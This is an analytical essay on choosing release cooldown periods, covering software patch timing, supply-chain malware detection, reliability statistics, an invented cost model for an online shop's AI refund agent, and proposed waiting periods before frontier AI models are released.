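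In June, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer the rest. The deadlines run from 3 to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. Agencies get three days to fix a flaw that meets all four of the order's risk criteria, and must also check whether attackers have already got in, CyberScoop reports. Garrity lists the criteria as evidence of exploitation, ease of automation, high technical impact and public exposure.

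### Waiting compared with neglect

A cooldown of a few days is short compared with how long most organisations already take to patch. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) describes a Moody's report in which the median time to patch a known exploited flaw was 87 days.

*A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) followed 832 flaws in packages on Maven, the main registry for Java. Projects that had Dependabot proposing routine updates adopted the repaired version after a median of 10.4 days, compared with 110.6 days for projects without it. Projects that use Dependabot are probably better maintained in other ways, which would explain part of the difference. But a project that turned on automatic updates with a seven-day cooldown could plausibly get repairs months sooner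 than before.

A cooldown can delay a fix by more than its stated length if a project updates on a fixed schedule. Suppose a company installs updates on the first of each month and has a seven-day cooldown. A fix released six days before the first is still too new that day, so the company installs it a month later, about 36 days after release. Omelchenko (2026) argues in *Mean Time to Remediate Is Not a Fielding Model* that companies hide such effects when they report only an average delay. In Omelchenko's mathematical model, three companies have the same average delay of 30 days, but the one that updates every two months loses 17.4 per cent of its capacity to keep up with attackers. The loss is 5.2 per cent with monthly updates and 1.3 per cent with fortnightly ones. The inputs are illustrative, so the ranking is more useful than the percentages. Omelchenko also recommends recording emergency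 and routine fixes separately, since a fast emergency process can make a slow routine one look better than it is.

### Why security fixes skip the cooldown, and who could abuse that

Dependabot and Renovate let security fixes through immediately because staying on a version with a published flaw is usually riskier than updating. For an ordinary update, the new version is the more likely danger. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, rejects cooldowns altogether. ReversingLabs quotes his objection that a new version "may contain an important security fix that needs to be deployed immediately".

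The exemption answers much of that objection, but only when the tool can identify an update as a security fix, and often it can't. In the Maven study, 43 per cent of the fixes carried no public sign that they concerned security. For about 82 per cent of the flaws with complete dates, the fixed version came out before the flaw appeared in the US government's public database. Until somebody publishes the flaw, such a fix looks like any other update and the cooldown delays it. Maintainers stay quiet to avoid alerting attackers, which made more sense when an expert needed several weeks to find a flaw by comparing two versions.

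An attacker who got a malicious release treated as a security fix would reach every cooldown user at once, before scanners and maintainers could react. A false vulnerability notice would attract attention, but that might come too late if the malware acted as fast as it did in the axios attack.

Two changes would make the exemption harder to abuse. A tool could accept a vulnerability notice only if someone other than the package's publisher had confirmed it. It could also hold even urgent fixes for about an hour while scanners ran, since Socket's scanner flagged the axios malware within minutes. This would add little delay for most organisations, which already take weeks to apply urgent fixes.

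### Choosing a length from past detection times

The simplest way to choose a wait is to decide what share of failures it should catch, then pick the length that would have caught that share in the past. Statisticians call this length a quantile. In William Woodruff's review of ten supply-chain attacks, a seven-day wait would have caught eight and a 14-day wait nine.

Ten cases are too few to set the upper end. Suppose a project waits as long as the longest of ten past cases, hoping to catch at least 90 per cent of future attacks. Even if the ten were a random sample, the wait would miss that target about 35 per cent of the time, because 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35. The project would need 29 cases to bring the chance of missing it below 5 per cent.

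The method suits hijacked packages because there are many of them and their detection times are well recorded, but there is hardly any such data for frontier models.

### Choosing a length from exposure

A developer can instead end the wait once the release has had a set number of uses without a serious failure. If the target is 3,000 uses, a service with 100 uses a day needs 30 days and one with 10,000 needs about seven hours. This method suits faults that occur at random.

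The disappointing part is how little a quiet period shows. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer can predict after a program has run for *t* hours without failing. If the observer has no earlier knowledge of the program, and failures strike at a constant but unknown rate, the chance that it runs for another *s* hours without failing is

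*t*/(*t* + *s*)

When *s* equals *t*, this probability is one half, so a program that has run quietly for a thousand hours has only an even chance of another quiet thousand. It would have to run quietly for nine thousand hours before that chance reached 90 per cent.

The result is even less favourable for canary releases. If 1 per cent of users have a new version for a week, it gets as much use as all users would give it in 1.7 hours. So after a week without failures, an observer with no other information should expect an even chance of the first failure within 1.7 hours of a full release. This is a good argument for releasing in several stages. If each stage adds as much use as all the earlier ones combined, each has an even chance of passing without a failure, and a failure that does appear will usually affect far fewer people than it would after a jump from 1 per cent to everyone.

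Engineers usually do know something beforehand, and the full formula includes it. In the simplest version, earlier evidence counts as *b* extra hours of quiet use:

(*b* + *t*)/(*b* + *t* + *s*)

Suppose a library is so well tested that a small update to it can be treated as if it had already run for 10,000 hours without a failure. After the update runs for 100 hours without a failure, its chance of running another 100 without one is 10,100/10,200, or 99 per cent. For an entirely new program with the same 100-hour record, the chance is 100/200, or 50 per cent.

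Most of the confidence in the library therefore comes from the credit, so somebody has to justify that credit. Littlewood and Strigini write that people commonly think the risk of unforeseen behaviour rises with novelty, but that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. They also show that testing becomes almost irrelevant when the required time without failure is long enough. Somebody who tests for only a thousand hours but wants to expect a million without failure essentially has to believe in the million before testing begins.

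Littlewood and Strigini give a related formula for a development method that has succeeded *n* times out of *n*. If nothing else is known about the method, the expected chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). CrowdStrike released four trouble-free files before its July 2024 outage, which gives an expected chance of five in six that the next file would also be trouble-free.

### Choosing a length from expected loss

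Neither of these methods weighs what the wait costs. The classic attempt to do so is Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*. They start from two risks that move in opposite directions. A new patch may be faulty, but this becomes less likely with each day that other people use it without complaint. Meanwhile, an unpatched machine becomes more likely to suffer a break-in as attackers learn about the flaw. Their rule is to install the patch at the first time *t* when

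chance the patch is faulty × cost of recovering from it + cost of installing it ≤ chance of a break-in by then × cost of recovering from that

If installation costs almost nothing and a break-in costs *C* times as much as a faulty patch, the rule becomes

*p*<sub>fail</sub>(*t*) ≤ *C* × *p*<sub>breach</sub>(*t*)

To estimate the chance that a patch is faulty, Beattie and colleagues examined 136 entries from a public list of vulnerabilities, dated 1999 to 2001. Vendors had issued patches for 112 of them and later revised or withdrew 20, or about 18 per cent. The median time before somebody announced that one of these 20 was faulty was 17.5 days, and in one case it took 500. When the researchers plotted the times, the curve levelled off at about 10 days and again at about 30, and they recommended installing patches at one of those points.

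The recommended 10 and 30 days come entirely from the data on faulty patches, which is only half of their method. They had no good data on break-ins, which vary greatly between organisations, so they left each administrator to estimate that risk. Given the median, a ten-day wait would have caught at most half of the faulty patches. They had only 20 cases and wanted more data before trusting the shape of the curve. They add in a footnote, as an "amusing aside", that the advice would become much less effective if everyone followed it.

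The rule also differs slightly from minimising the total loss. It gives the day when the two risks are equal, but the total is lowest on the day when waiting longer would add more to one risk than it removed from the other. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams later developed a fuller economic model of when large organisations should patch.

Several of the inputs have changed since 2002. The chance of a break-in now rises within hours or days for flaws that attackers want to exploit. Automatic updates have made patches easy to install, as Beattie and colleagues expected. Automatic crash reports have probably made faulty patches quicker to spot, although nobody appears to have repeated the count of 20 with recent patches. The largest change is that a new release may now be malicious. Beattie and colleagues worried about honest mistakes, which reinstalling often fixes, but a hijacked release may steal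 passwords that let the attacker into other systems.

### One shop, three decisions

An online shop can use the same approach for three different releases. All the numbers here are invented. For a wait of *w* days,

expected loss = chance the release is bad × share of bad releases still undetected after *w* days × damage + daily cost of waiting × *w*

One software update in 1,000 is malicious or seriously faulty and would cost the shop $1 million. For a routine update, each day of waiting costs $10 in missed improvements. An urgent fix closes a flaw that attackers are using. Without it, the shop has a 0.2 per cent chance each day of losing $1 million, so waiting costs an average of $2,000 a day.

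The third release would let an AI agent issue refunds. It has a 10 per cent chance of a serious fault that would cost $400,000, and each day of delay costs $300 in staff time. Faults in the agent also take longer to find, because many appear only in unusual cases.

| Wait | Bad updates still undetected | Loss, routine update | Loss, urgent fix | Agent faults still undetected | Loss, agent ability |
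|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 per cent | $1,000 | $1,000 | 100 per cent | $40,000 |
| 1 day | 40 per cent | $410 | $2,400 | 95 per cent | $38,300 |
| 3 days | 25 per cent | $280 | $6,250 | 90 per cent | $36,900 |
| 7 days | 15 per cent | $220 | $14,150 | 80 per cent | $34,100 |
| 14 days | 10 per cent | $240 | $28,100 | 65 per cent | $30,200 |
| 30 days | 7 per cent | $370 | $60,070 | 40 per cent | $25,000 |
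| 60 days | 5 per cent | $650 | $120,050 | 25 per cent | $28,000 |

Of these waits, seven days is best for the routine update, zero for the urgent fix and 30 for the agent. The result for the routine update hardly changes between three and 14 days, so the shop needn't worry much about the exact number. For the urgent fix, a one-day wait more than doubles the expected loss.

Under Beattie and colleagues' rule, the wait would be 14 days for the routine update and 60 for the agent, since those are the first rows where the cost of waiting exceeds the remaining risk. Both are longer than the best wait, but not disastrously so.

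The best wait is shorter for an urgent fix than for a routine update because attackers now write exploits quickly. If they needed a month to write one, waiting a week would cost the shop no more than for a routine update, and seven days would be best for both. But if attackers started disguising malware as security fixes, so that one urgent fix in 100 was bad, installing immediately would cost $10,000 on average, compared with $6,000 for waiting a day. The exemption for security fixes therefore makes sense only while attackers rarely manage to abuse it.

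Capping the agent's refunds would help the shop more than choosing the perfect wait. If the cap limited the loss from a fault to $20,000, the expected loss with no wait would fall to $2,000, and a one-day wait would cost more than it saved. The calculation also depends on the agent's faults showing up at other shops, or in a small trial, during the wait.

### Windows in use and proposed

The windows below have several different purposes, so a longer one isn't necessarily more cautious than a shorter one.

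| Window | Where it comes from | Purpose | Evidence for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | VS Code, for automatic updates of extensions | Catch malicious releases | Weak, since several hijacked packages in 2026 stayed up longer |
| 12 hours | Vishal Agarwal of Averlo, quoted by ReversingLabs | The same | One attack, on axios, which lasted three hours |
| 48 hours | gem.coop, for Ruby packages | The same | Longer than the axios attack and both LiteLLM attacks |
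| 3 days | Dependabot's default | The same | Covers attacks that people spot within hours, with time to respond |
| No more than 3 days | CISA, for the most dangerous flaws | Limit exposure to a known flaw | Fast attacks on some flaws, though most see none |
| 7 days | The most common cooldown setting | Catch malicious releases | Eight of ten prominent attacks |
| 10 or 30 days | Beattie and colleagues | Catch faulty patches | 20 faulty patches from around 2000 |
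| 14 days | Anthropic's own rule | Inspect a model before it helps build the next | No detection times, and the company calls it an experiment |
| 21 days | Snyk, for proposed upgrades | Catch malicious releases | Nine of the same ten attacks, no more than 14 days would catch |
| Up to 30 days | US government's early access to models | Test for dangerous abilities | Little public information |
| 60 to 90 days | Amodei's proposed law | Inspect a model before it helps build the next | Models of how much it would slow progress, but not of what it would catch |
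| 90 days | Custom for reporting flaws to vendors | Give the vendor time for a repair | Economic theory supports a deadline, and long practice supports this one |
| About 168 days | Landolt and colleagues' game | Give defenders a head start | Estimated success rates and an assumed cost of delay |

There is less evidence for longer waits. Records of real attacks support cooldowns of a few days, though the sample is small and biased towards famous attacks. The practitioners that ReversingLabs interviewed looked at much the same attacks and recommended anything from 12 hours to a week. The disagreement is modest because the extra days mainly protect against malware that is harder to notice and slow responses at weekends. Nobody has comparable records for the longer waits proposed for AI models.

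### A date or a test?

A fixed wait is easy to announce and check, and it gives other people a date to plan around. A deadline can also make them work faster. Landolt and colleagues trace the formal argument for disclosure deadlines to an economic model in which the best deadline is long enough for a vendor to write a patch but short enough to make the vendor hurry. A fixed wait for defenders could work the same way, since a hospital that knows when a model will become public has a reason to finish its repairs by then.

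A fixed waiting period can end before anyone has done the work it was meant to allow. Developers can avoid this by waiting for evidence instead, as Anthropic does in holding a release until its classifiers improve, but a developer in a hurry may accept weak evidence, and a nervous one may never be satisfied.

Combining the two works better than using either alone. The shop could require at least 14 days, so that slow faults have some time to appear, and at least 3,000 refunds in a limited trial without a serious error. If the trial handles 100 refunds a day, the second condition takes 30 days. The shop could also set a date, say day 60, when somebody must release, change or abandon the ability. It should write down what counts as a serious error before the trial begins.

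The rule also has to cover repairs made after the trial finds a fault. Keeping the original date treats the repaired version as if it had already had all the earlier use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault of any size, so the only way to gain confidence in repaired safety-critical software is to run it for a long time again. Patch data from Beattie and colleagues support this warning, since three of the 19 replacements for faulty patches were also faulty, almost the same rate as for the originals.

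Restarting the full wait after every small repair would be excessive and would discourage developers from making repairs. A reasonable compromise is to restart the count of uses only for whatever the repair could affect. For a language model, that could easily be everything the model does, because further training to remove one fault can change its behaviour elsewhere.

### Should a bigger jump mean a longer wait?

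The formula for prior evidence suggests that the wait should be longer for a model that differs more from its predecessor. If the differences are slight, much of the predecessor's record still applies, so a short trial adds to a long history. Less of that record applies to a model with abilities that no earlier model had, and its developers may not yet have tests for those abilities.

Deciding how much longer is difficult. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini found no good measure of similarity for ordinary software, and the labs' dispute over perplexity suggests that AI developers haven't agreed on one for capability. A rule with a few broad categories would be easier to apply than a formula. A minor update might wait a week, and a model that could do something dangerous for the first time might wait until examiners had tested that ability.

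Developers could avoid a longer wait by dividing one large change into many small ones. Smaller changes may be good in themselves, since Littlewood and Strigini recommend changing as little as possible from one trusted design to the next. But they add that each version must stay in use long enough to build up a convincing record. Ten small changes in ten weeks would not meet that condition, so a rule should base the wait on the total change since the last version that went through a full wait.

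Each day of waiting also forgoes more benefit when the agent is more capable. In the shop's example, doubling the damage the agent could do would move the best wait from 30 days to 60, but if the agent's daily value also doubled, the best wait would return to 30. A bigger jump in capability therefore justifies a longer wait when the possible damage grows faster than the benefit, or when the new faults are harder to find. A model that is much better at writing marketing copy may meet neither condition, while one that has gained the ability to break into computer systems probably meets both.
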